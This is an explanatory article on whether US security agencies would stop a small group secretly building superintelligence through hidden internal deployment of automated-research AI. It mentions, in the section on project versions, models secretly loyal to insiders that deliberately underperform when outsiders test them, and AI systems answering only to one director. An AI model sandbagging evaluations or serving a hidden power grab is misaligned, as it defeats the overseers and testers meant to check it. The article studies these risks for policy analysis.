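# Would national security agencies stop a small group from building superintelligence in a secret, government-linked project?

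## The scenario, the people in it and the agencies concerned

A small-group project is an AI project in which only a handful to a few dozen people know what the newest systems can do and decide how to use them. Some writers on AI risk expect such a project, inside an AI company or a classified government programme, to build superintelligence, which is AI far beyond the best human minds. A common reply is that the national security state would never allow it. The national security state includes the president's security staff, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, and the parts of the justice, commerce and energy departments that handle national security.

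In the scenario, some executives and a few engineers at an American AI company have a system that can do the work of the company's research staff. They use it to build its successor, and the successor builds a better one. The company keeps selling an older, weaker model, and most employees, the public and most of the government do not know how good the internal system is. Would anyone with the power to take the project away from this group do so before the group has superintelligence?

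### What the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. This is close to the wording in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), an essay by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo that lays out much of the scenario. Other definitions are less demanding. Google DeepMind, quoted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, wrote of AI that matches humans at "most" cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds the condition that the system works without help or oversight. This matters for secrecy because if a system needs a large team to steer it, everyone on that team knows about it.

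Superintelligence means an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The US government now uses the term more broadly. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), that makes the executive branch write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which covers the same technologies that an existing statute defines as AI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a definition for Congress to enact. So a "Super Intelligence Force" in Washington is a task force on AI in general, and its name is not evidence that anyone in government expects superintelligence in the stricter sense.

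Internal deployment is a developer's use of an AI system inside its own organisation, before or without releasing it. Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that companies typically announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the safety organisation Apollo Research, think companies could keep some systems in-house permanently. They say an internal system may have fewer safeguards and wider permissions than the one on sale, and that the company may restrict it to selected people and use it for AI research.

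It matters whether a rule or promise about "deployment" covers a company's internal use of its own models. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), a company called OpenBrain has agreed to share its models with Britain's AI institute before deployment. OpenBrain counts only external deployment, so it tells the institute nothing about models it uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that actual regulation has the same gap, because most legal duties begin when a company releases a system to outsiders.

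### Why automated research lets a project shrink

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems. It could make it easier for a company's leaders to keep secrets from their colleagues. As long as researchers need the newest model to do their jobs, a company that denies them access slows itself down. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could change. Leaders restrict access to the strongest systems on security grounds, which outsiders may well applaud, but exempt themselves. AI systems then take over the research, so excluding people no longer slows it. By the end, perhaps only senior leaders can use the best system.

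*AI 2027* illustrates the change with invented numbers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a coding system, which it estimates are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. It keeps its engineers because the AI still lacks their judgement about which research to try. In June, removing every human would still halve the pace of research. By September the humans can barely follow what the AIs are doing. During these months, a Defense Department contract requires staff to hold security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect politics and some who sympathise with AI safety. Because so much of the work is automated, losing them does the company little harm.

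The mechanism is plausible, although none of this is evidence about a real company, and it could work before superintelligence exists. In the same scenario, an AI that beats the best human at every kind of AI research arrives about four months before one that beats humans at everything. A project could therefore stop needing most of its researchers just when outsiders would have most reason to intervene.

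"Small" describes the number of people who know about the project and make the decisions. The company around them may still have thousands of employees who maintain data centres, sell the older model and guard the doors. Even a small group needs a lot of hardware. OpenBrain has a fifth of the world's computing power, and a shortage of computing power still limits its research.

### Three versions of the project

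People who argue about the scenario often have different projects in mind, and the state plays a different part in each.

In version A, company leaders hide the project from the whole government. Forethought suggests that a few people might manage this by developing successive models with AI labour alone. If those models were secretly loyal to them, they could order a model to do badly on purpose when outsiders tested it. Kokotajlo says that developers could hardly conceal the training if AGI had to learn from millions of live customer conversations, but he does not expect AGI to need that.

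In version B, company leaders share the project with a few White House officials but not with the agencies. Kokotajlo expects something like this because he thinks a president who already knows about the project is unlikely to shut it down. *AI 2027* describes something between this and a government programme. Its inner circle consists of the immediate team, the company's leadership and security staff, and a few dozen officials. But OpenBrain also shows its model to the National Security Council and the Defense Department, and after China steals the model, military and intelligence personnel join the company's security team. The project continues even though the agencies know a great deal about it.

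Version C is a formal government programme known only to a short list of people. Its likely legal form is a special access programme, a classified programme that only named people can enter and that has tighter limits than ordinary secrecy. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes a fictional "Project Prometheus", in which the US government of 2030 pools the country's leading AI development under one authority. The director, Dr Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) also starts from a government-run project and looks for ways to make one less dangerous. In this version, the insiders hold their posts lawfully and the state's own secrecy protects them, so the state could block the project only if one part of it overruled another.

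A project can move between versions. Leaders who start by telling nobody may later brief the president, and a classified contract may follow. The project may also come under soft nationalisation, meaning government control of a company through contracts, orders, conditions and oversight, without ownership. Stix and colleagues do not cover government projects, but say that many of their concerns about internal deployment would still apply after such a change. Even so, different evidence is relevant to each version. An excellent record of uncovering corporate secrets would be strong evidence that version A would be discovered, but would be almost irrelevant to version C. For version B, the relevant evidence is what the agencies can do when the White House does not want them to act.

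### Two meanings of "ten people on the inside"

The phrase comes from *Ten people on the inside*, a January 2025 post by Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris imagines a careless company in a great hurry, with ten employees who are seriously worried about misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend). These ten are not conspirators, and they have little influence. He sometimes pictures them with 3 per cent of the company's computing power and almost no political capital, so the company keeps them only as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. He considers what safety work they could still get done.

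The phrase also refers to the few who hold control. A reader who commented under the post described this group as a "company-inside-the-company". In this scenario, automation lets the leaders manage with a tiny core, and the firm's main business becomes a superintelligence project that only a small trusted group knows about. The leaders might do this because they fear leaks or want to seize power. The reader raised it as a reason Shlegeris's ten could fail, since the leaders would shut them out along with other colleagues.

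Kokotajlo's essay describes both groups. A few dozen people are assigned to check whether the newest AI is trustworthy, and a similarly small number of executives and officials read their reports and decide which warnings to believe. For the question of blocking, only the executives and officials count as insiders, because they control the project and the safety staff don't, even if they work in the same office.

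### The agencies

The national security state is a set of bodies with separate jobs, few of which involve watching American companies.

- The president's security staff, under the national security adviser, coordinate the agencies and bring decisions to the president. They command no troops and no investigators. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on a directive about AI in national security describes a chain of command that runs from the American people through the elected president to the soldier.
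- The Director of National Intelligence heads the intelligence community and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. Jay Clayton has held the post since 3 August 2026. In October Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which, as KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports, is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* gives it 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the government's own role.
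- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), its director decides which models have hacking abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. They take part voluntarily. The 30 days also count back from a planned release, and a model that never leaves the company has no such date.
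- The FBI investigates federal crimes and hunts foreign spies inside the United States. It belongs to a new Justice Department task force on AI, whose targets, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. A secret project that broke no law would not obviously be among them.
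- The Defense Department runs the armed forces and buys AI from the companies that make it, which gives it some influence through contracts. Since September 2025 it has also used the name Department of War, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes.
- The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls exports of sensitive technology. Its rules can treat the sharing of controlled technology with a foreign national in California as an export. An export-control directive, an order that bars a company from giving foreign nationals access to a technology even inside the country, can therefore reach into the company's own offices.
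- The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons. Under a programme called the Genesis Mission, which ExecutiveGov's *Trump Signs EO Establishing Genesis Mission to Bolster AI Use* describes, the energy secretary has to join up the laboratories' data, computing and expertise. That makes the department a more natural host for version C than a policeman for version A.
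- The House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the intelligence agencies, authorise their spending and receive classified briefings. Senators on the committee also question nominees, as they questioned Clayton in July 2026, in the hearing that Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) shows. The committees cannot order a company to stop anything.

None of the listed bodies has the standing job of stopping an AI project because of what the AI can do. Trump's June order bars reading its model reviews as a licensing requirement. All the bodies except the two committees answer to the president.

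### Five things the state could do

Suppose that some of these officials do learn of a small-group project. They have roughly five courses open to them.

1. Ignore it. They doubt the reports, or think the matter belongs to somebody else.
2. Supervise it. They ask for tests, audits, reports or better security, and the insiders go on making the decisions.
3. Join it. A few officials enter the circle and give the project protection, money or computing power in return for access.
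4. Take it over. The government puts its own people in charge of what the project trains and how anyone uses the result.
5. Stop it. The government ends the training and use of the system, if necessary by shutting down the hardware.

An agency blocks a project only if it stops the project or takes it over, so that the insiders no longer make the decisions. The reply that the state "would never allow it" is about who ends up in control, and the state can supervise a project extensively without changing who controls it. For example, after signing a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026, AI companies undertook to set up internal control teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An independent committee is to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. Auditors may find something that leads the government to step in, but until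 it does, each company's leaders decide what to train.

When a government joins a project, it can appear to be controlling it from outside while strengthening the people who run it. In *AI 2027*, the president receives a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalisation, and he settles for extra security requirements in OpenBrain's defence contract. Later his officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres and hand them to OpenBrain. By then the government is deeply involved, and the project is safer from interference than before.

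Soft nationalisation is hard to classify because the term covers anything from mild oversight to effective command. Whatever the arrangement is called in the contract, the government has taken over the project if it can and does overrule the company's leaders on training, access and use, but is only supervising if it can do no more than inspect and advise.

If the state takes over the project, it removes one set of insiders, but the new managers may be just as few and just as secretive. A version A project would then become a version C project, and a small group would still be building superintelligence even though the state had blocked the original one.

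## The argument that the state would take control in time

People who say the state would never allow a private superintelligence are making four claims: that the state is stronger than any company, that its security officials will understand what advanced AI means, that they will then find it easy to take control, and that they will do so before the company's AI makes the company stronger than the state.

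Seth Herd, who writes about how to prevent misalignment, gives the simplest version of the argument in *Governments will take control of AGI before it’s ASI, right?*. He expects a visit from a few officials. In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, in which he expects a much larger effort, something like the programme that built the atomic bomb.

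### Herd's argument: a few officials at the door

Herd points out that a government does not need to build AGI to control it, because it has a monopoly on force. The company's staff and computers have to be somewhere, and if they move abroad they come within reach of another government's soldiers. He expects politicians to miss what AGI means until it is too late, but he does not believe that national security staff will collectively miss it. He agrees with sceptics that outright nationalisation is unlikely, but thinks the state can do without it. In his scenario, a couple of armed officials visit the company and tell its leaders that the government wants a part in every important decision. He thinks existing security law would probably cover this, though he is not a lawyer and cites GPT-4o as his legal consultant. If it didn't, he expects Congress would change the law very fast. He calls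 all this highly probable but not certain.

The claim about force is the hardest to dispute. One reader argued against it, saying that technology companies now have power over politicians. Elections depend on voters who spend much of their time online, where a platform can quietly show them more bad news about one candidate than another. Officials might also have to plan a takeover using the companies' own messaging services. Herd answered that this could apply to Google and Meta but not to OpenAI or Anthropic, which do not control media, and that a government relying on existing law would need no secret cross-party plan. That answer seems fair if the company has only ordinary business influence. It is much weaker if the company's AI is already far better than people at hacking and persuasion, so the claim about force depends on the claim about timing.

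Officials can also force their way into a building without knowing what they will find there. If only thirty people understand the system, officials will need help from some of them to run it or to check that it is really off.

Events have supported Herd's prediction that security officials would take an interest in AI generally. In *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a directive for the FBI and the intelligence director's office to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier developers, the companies that make the most capable AI systems. It also requires agencies to guard those companies' models and data centres from foreign adversaries. But Herd expects more and more people to take notice as AI visibly approaches AGI, and he assumes that the efforts to build it are visible too. That assumption fails if leaders hide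 their best system. An official can be convinced that AGI would change the balance of power and still not know that a company in San Francisco has it.

Even an official who understands the stakes may not want to stop the project. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director who leads the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that "the risk of not being first is high". He added, in remarks quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), that being first would help the country deal with the risks from its adversaries. Someone who believes this has a reason to protect whichever American company is ahead.

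A story from November 2026 suggests that some officials think they need little formal power to take control, much as Herd describes. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a Washington Post report that Pentagon leaders wanted Jensen Huang back as chief executive of Nvidia, which makes AI chips, and discussed using the Defense Production Act as leverage. The Act lets the president direct private companies to supply the military, but it offers no clear way to install a chief executive. One unnamed official said it could still serve as a warning, since the government could push more of Nvidia's production into military work. This is weak evidence, because a Pentagon official denied that the conversations happened and it is unclear whether any such message reached Nvidia. If the story is true, it supports Herd, but the pressure officials discussed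 was meant to put a company's leader back in charge.

Herd's visitors ask for a part in the decisions, which may not include the power to block the project. If they get a say but not the final one, they have joined the insiders rather than taken over the project. A reader suggested that government involvement might just mean companies adding people like Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director, to their boards. Herd accepted this as the low end of what he had in mind, but one retired general on a board does not take control of a project away from its executives.

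The timing matters most, and it depends largely on whether the AI that first alarms governments can also do AI research. If it can take over long, routine office jobs but cannot design its successor, and an AI able to do so would need at least a hundred times as much computing power, the economic shock comes first. Governments may then have years to bring the largest data centres under control. If one system can do both, governments become alarmed when the project may need only months more (about four in *AI 2027*), and other developers may already have the hardware and methods to repeat the work.

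People who share Herd's view answer that officials could still seize a project midway, while its AI is at roughly human level, and that governments often act this late and this crudely. Officials could do so if they knew about the project. But the insiders in a small-group project sell only the older model, so the shock to the job market that would alert everyone may not come in time for officials to act.

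### Aschenbrenner's forecast: a government project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner finds it absurd to think that the US government would let a start-up develop superintelligence. He thinks a private company cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing the model and should not control a weapon that might let its chief executive overthrow the government. He adds that competing companies may race ahead when they ought to agree to slow down for a few months and solve safety problems, and that no company can hold an alliance of democracies together or stop hostile states from building superintelligence.

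He expects the change to come late but very fast, as it did in March 2020, when the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down and spending trillions within weeks. In his scenario, scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is near. Then something frightening happens, such as an AI helping novices to make biological weapons, an AI breaking into critical systems on its own, or the discovery of how far Chinese spies have penetrated the AI companies. The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027, and a government project is under way by 2027 or 2028.

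Aschenbrenner doesn't think the government has to own the companies. The Defense Department might deal with them as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture with the AI companies and the firms that run the data centres. The companies would merge their efforts more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

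Aschenbrenner calls this project inevitable but leaves open when the government will realise what is happening. It might do so a couple of years ahead, or only in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the period in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. That timing could determine whether a small group keeps control of its project. Even if he is right that the state always takes charge in the end, a few people could still have superintelligence first.

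Some critics accept his premises about investment, AGI and military importance but reject his conclusion. Armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computers, yet no government set up a Manhattan Project for electricity. Governments mostly buy these goods from private producers, and often are not the largest customer. They can do this because only the last few steps of making a weapon have to stay secret. Many firms can supply power to a factory, but only people with the blueprints and the right engineers can build a B-2 bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees so much of their supply chain. If AI is a general input, which each user has to combine with private data and tools, the armed forces can protect their own applications without taking control of the developers.

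Defenders of the forecast reply that AI does have a step that is hard to reproduce, as uranium enrichment is for a bomb. Training a model requires an enormous cluster of advanced chips, but a thief can skip this step by copying the finished model. The software that adapts a model to a task is cheap by comparison. A government that wants to keep AGI from China therefore has to guard the model itself, which involves it in the company's operations.

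Superintelligence in the strict sense seems more like the bomb than like electricity, because it could do for itself much of the adapting that current models need from their users. But officials have to decide whether to take control before it exists, when they can see only a range of useful products. As long as AI looks to them like electricity, they have little reason to treat its developer as if it were building a bomb.

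The two projects also began differently. The Mint opinion piece *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* calls them polar opposites because the US government initiated and oversaw the work on the bomb and understood the science. A government knows about a project it starts from the first day, but officials have to learn about AI systems from the companies that build them.

A government might also worry about how rivals would react. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence*, a Common Dreams article hostile to the administration, cites a 2025 argument by Eric Schmidt, Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang that any state openly seeking a monopoly on superintelligence would provoke sabotage, including attacks on its data centres. Officials who believe this might decide against a national project, or start one and keep it secret, which would be version C.

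### The forecast against events up to December 2026

Many of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and money have held up. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker article that credits him with foreseeing AI infrastructure spending on the scale of the US defence budget, Chinese spying on AI companies, and AI that outperforms people with doctorates at intellectual tasks.

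Aschenbrenner's political predictions have done worse than his technical ones. Dubach, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a review of the essay two years on, counted eight technology and infrastructure predictions confirmed by May 2026 and eight political-economy predictions falsified. Dubach argues that a vivid story with dates works for things that follow steady trends, such as computing power and investment, but fails for elections and coalitions. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, is more favourable, with three major predictions on track, one clearly wrong and four undecided, though its author says that AI probably generated more than 30 per cent of the text. The government project is a political prediction, so Aschenbrenner's success in predicting chips and spending is weak evidence that it will come true.

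By early December 2026, no government project of the kind he described had become public, though officials had invoked the Manhattan Project. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* recounts that a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024 and that the energy secretary spoke of "Manhattan Project 2" a few months later. The order that set up the Genesis Mission compares the task with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, according to Common Dreams. But the Genesis Mission concerns the national laboratories, and the Super Intelligence Force will not function as an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express.

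Events look more like the looser arrangement that Aschenbrenner allowed for. In July the White House was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked its "ad-hoc" strategy and the companies proposed ways to keep their federal contracts. On 3 December officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the September accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, and monitoring to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected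 ways. The six companies are still separate, and each is setting up its own controls.

Some people in Washington have grown more worried, as he predicted, but they don't agree on what to do. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, wanted the state to take over the companies. Adam Thierer had already argued the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). So by late 2026 people were still arguing about nationalisation.

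Aschenbrenner's dates run to 2028, so his forecast can't be called wrong yet, but his more recent predictions fit it awkwardly. Anthropic is now one of his investment fund's largest bets, and his latest letter to investors suggests that Anthropic's annualised revenue could reach $1.2 trillion at the end of 2027, according to The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky*. A company with those prospects does not sound like one whose best researchers are about to move to a secure site, although a defence contractor can have other customers.

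### How a takeover can leave a few people in charge

One of Aschenbrenner's main objections to private development is that a chief executive could stage a coup. He adds in a footnote that the executive would not need his employees' cooperation, because AI would have taken over most of their work. If the forecast is right, the same would apply to whoever runs the government's project. Its few hundred researchers would undergo extreme vetting and constant monitoring, work in rooms built for classified material, and have less freedom to leave. They would probably find it harder to warn outsiders than a company's staff do now. Their number could fall to a few dozen as AI took over the research.

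Aschenbrenner argues that the state has checks that companies lack, such as courts, a constitution and generals who refuse illegal orders, and that these have survived for hundreds of years. He acknowledges that secrecy can get round them. Congress and even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. That would help, but the checks he relies on work through people who know what is going on and whose cooperation the leader needs. There are fewer such people when a project is secret and more of its work is automated.

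State control can also concentrate decisions by design. War on the Rocks gives the example of American nuclear weapons, which the president alone can decide to launch. Members of Congress have proposed limits on that authority, and polls suggest that most Americans are uncomfortable with it.

People also use "take control" for much weaker measures, such as the White House choosing the customers for a new model or agreeing on secret safety measures with a few executives. In both cases, the same people still run the project.

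### Five steps to blocking a project, with a worked example

For an agency to block a small-group project, all of the following have to happen.

1. The agency notices. Someone there learns that the project exists and roughly what its AI can do.
2. It judges the project a threat. Officials have to conclude that leaving the insiders in charge is more dangerous than removing them, which is a stronger belief than thinking AI important.
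3. It holds a power that reaches the project, even if the company uses the system only internally.
4. It acts in time, before the insiders have superintelligence or anything else that would let them resist.
5. Nobody above overrules it. For most agencies this means that the president lets the action stand.

An example with invented numbers shows how the steps combine. If an agency had an 80 per cent chance of getting through each of the five steps, given that it had got through the earlier ones, its chance of getting through all five would be 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 per cent. It would fail about two times in three, even though it would probably succeed at each step it reached.

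Several agencies might try, however. Suppose three of them take the first four steps independently, and one president then decides whether to overrule them. Each agency has a chance of 0.8 to the fourth power, about 41 per cent, of getting as far as the president. The chance that all three fall short is 0.59 cubed, or about 21 per cent, so there is a 79 per cent chance that at least one gets that far. Multiplying this by the 80 per cent chance that the president lets the action stand gives an overall chance of success of about 64 per cent.

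Now suppose that the president favours the insiders, and that the chance of his letting the action stand is only 10 per cent. The result falls to about 8 per cent. Even if the agencies never failed at any of the first four steps, it would rise only to 10 per cent.

| Invented case | Chance of blocking the project |
|---|---|
| One agency, 80% at each step | 33% |
| Three agencies, independent in the first four steps | 64% |
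| Three agencies that all rely on one source to notice the project | 57% |
| Three agencies that also share one judgement of the threat | 49% |
| Three agencies that pool their efforts at each of the first four steps | 77% |
| Three independent agencies, 10% chance that the president lets them act | 8% |
| Three agencies that never fail, 10% chance that the president lets them act | 10% |

Herd could fairly object that almost anything looks unlikely once it is divided into enough steps. Asking how confident one is about each step addresses this. If each of the five steps is 95 per cent likely, a single agency blocks the project 77 per cent of the time, so his conclusion can still hold if he is nearly sure of all five.

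The 64 per cent figure holds only if the three agencies are independent, and real agencies are not. They may all rely on what the same company chooses to show them. If one source either alerts all three or alerts none, the figure drops to 57 per cent. If they also adopt a common view of the threat, it drops to 49 per cent. If they succeed or fail together at every step, it is the same as for a single agency.

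The US government's arrangements in 2026 push the agencies towards a common view. Clayton heads both the intelligence community and the Super Intelligence Force. The force's other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it answers to the president and his chief of staff. The force is also reviewing how the government learns of AI breaches and other incidents. If the Justice Department's AI task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they seek to open an AI investigation and again before they seek charges. Bracewell adds that this task force is the department's main point of contact with the Super Intelligence Force. People close to the White House may therefore learn of a prosecutor's case well before it reaches a court.

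Coordination can also help. In the simple model, each agency does everything alone, but in practice the FBI might discover a project and the Commerce Department might have the power to act on it. If the three agencies pool their efforts so that one agency's success at a step counts for all of them, the figure rises to 77 per cent, close to the 80 per cent limit set by the president's decision. The same task force could both spread information between agencies and discourage any of them from dissenting.

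The president's attitude affects the earlier steps too. Officials who expect him to overrule them have less reason to look hard or to call what they find a threat. In version A, where company leaders have deceived the president along with everyone else, he may well back an agency that exposes them, so the main uncertainty is whether anyone notices in time. In version B, the insiders have already spoken to the White House, and the case with a 10 per cent final step may be more relevant. In version C, the president may have approved the project himself, and an agency that wanted to block it would then have to persuade him to reverse his decision.

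## Whether the agencies would notice

An agency can find out that a small-group project exists much more easily than it can find out what the project's AI can do. The US government already knows which companies hope to build superintelligence, because several have said so publicly, and it knows where their largest data centres are. It can't easily tell whether a company's internal system is slightly better than the one it sells, or so much better that it has taken over the company's research.

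### What a project shows and what it hides

The hardware is the part of the project that outsiders could see most easily. Someone has to sell the chips, supply the electricity and build the data centres, and none of these people need to know what the project is for. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss a proposal for a government compound in the desert where top researchers would build superintelligence, and point out that satellites would easily spot it. Burying the data centre wouldn't help much, since they estimate that construction would take three to five times as long as usual and total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars.

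A small-group project inside an AI company needs no such compound, because it can use the company's ordinary data centres. The company already uses these to answer customers' questions, run experiments and train new models, and the same chips can do any of these jobs. An analyst can estimate from a site's electricity use how much computing it does, but not whether the chips are serving millions of office workers or running thousands of copies of an unreleased system that is designing its successor. If a company has far more chips than its customers seem to need, it might be hiding something or training next year's product.

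Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to help states tell dangerous projects from data centres that only run consumer services. One idea, which they call speculative, is an AI inspector that would examine a site's code and report little more than whether anyone there was creating a destabilising new model. The need for such inspections implies that satellite pictures and power bills are not enough to identify a dangerous project.

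Staff can reveal more. A large research effort normally requires hiring hundreds of people, whose former colleagues will have some idea what they left to do. A project that relies on AI labour can do without most of these hires, so this clue weakens as AI takes over the research. Restricting access to the newest model creates another clue, because some of the researchers who lose access will talk. But they can't say what the model can do. They can report only that their employer has become more secretive, which companies often do for commercial reasons.

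### The gap between a capability and its announcement

Kokotajlo guesses, without giving data, that three to nine months pass between a capability first appearing inside a company and its announcement. He expected the gap to grow. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* predicts that a company's leaders will keep AGI quiet for longer because they fear a public backlash, harder racing by competitors, and being shut down. They would also need fewer people than earlier secret industry projects such as Dragonfly, Google's censored search engine for China.

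How much a gap of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a guest post from the think tank Institute for Progress, that AI capabilities double every seven months in software development and every five months in cybersecurity. At those rates, a company's internal system would be 1.3 to 3.5 times as capable as the one an official knew about from its announcements. That may be tolerable, but if the internal system speeds up research, the same number of months hides much more progress. In *AI 2027*, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes four months, and a gap in the middle of Kokotajlo's range would hide all of it.

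Companies sometimes announce abilities they are holding back. Anthropic publicly warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model while keeping it from wide release, according to Business Standard's *US saw risk of Anthropic AI models being used by foreign military*. Such announcements can bring a company customers, investors and a reputation for caution. Leaders who expect the state to take their project away have much less to gain from publicity.

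Stix and colleagues explain why even ordinary companies might reveal less about their AI. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable staff, so a system that can do their work may be worth more inside the company than on the market. The leading company would pull further ahead and might offer customers less, which would take away outsiders' main way of judging what it can do. Stix and colleagues warn that a company could accumulate a great deal of power this way without anyone detecting it.

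They acknowledge that they have little evidence about what companies actually do, and say that no public evidence shows whether companies use internal systems with minimal scrutiny. They also examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. They concluded that most could be read so that "deploy" covers more than public or commercial release, and that some explicitly include internal use. A court or regulator would still have to adopt that reading, and someone would have to know that a system existed before applying the law to it.

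Their remedy is for a company to write a system card, a document describing a system's abilities and the tests it has been through, before using the system internally. The company would share the card with government agencies and might get energy supplies and better security in return. Some companies might well accept that bargain, but it offers little protection against leaders who want to hide a system, since they would write the card themselves.

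### What developers report about automated research

A project can shrink only as far as AI can replace its staff, so an agency would want to know how much AI research AI systems already do. Most of the public figures come from AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May. In September it reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It based the September figures on ratings by its own models.

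OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that, with people setting the priorities, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Humans still had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The independent evidence is scarcer and less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how good the agents are, but they suggest that agents can write most of the code and still be some way from replacing the researchers.

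An agency couldn't learn from any of these figures how many people know what a company's best system can do. Fist and colleagues say that much of the best information on automated research "remains inside company walls", and that the law requires companies to disclose very little of it. An official can follow Anthropic's percentage only as long as Anthropic publishes it. If Anthropic stopped, that would be a weak clue, since companies drop statistics for many reasons.

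### How the government gets its information

Government testers see the models that companies choose to show them, and the voluntary reviews set up in June 2026 cover models being prepared for release. Even then, testers can miss things. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had tested its Fable 5 model with the government and received approval before releasing it on 9 June. By 12 June, officials believed that users could get round one of its safeguards, and the commerce secretary ordered the company to stop foreign access, according to Business Standard. Anthropic replied that the bypass had uncovered only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Whoever was right, the government had changed its mind within three days of the release. Many outsiders start probing a model once it is public, but they cannot probe one that a company keeps internal.

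State laws require companies to disclose more. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California's law covers the right subject, but the company writes both the assessment and the summary, no outside auditor has to check them, and the summary goes to an emergency office rather than to the FBI.

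Two federal bills would bring the information closer to the national security agencies. Fist and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, under which developers would send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require reports on models that a company uses only internally, including any that has shown, unprompted, that it can greatly speed up or automate AI research. That last category closely fits the system a small-group project would rely on.

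Leaders willing to deceive the government could also break reporting laws. These laws can still help, because if hiding a model is illegal, investigators have grounds to ask for records and an uneasy employee has a specific offence to report.

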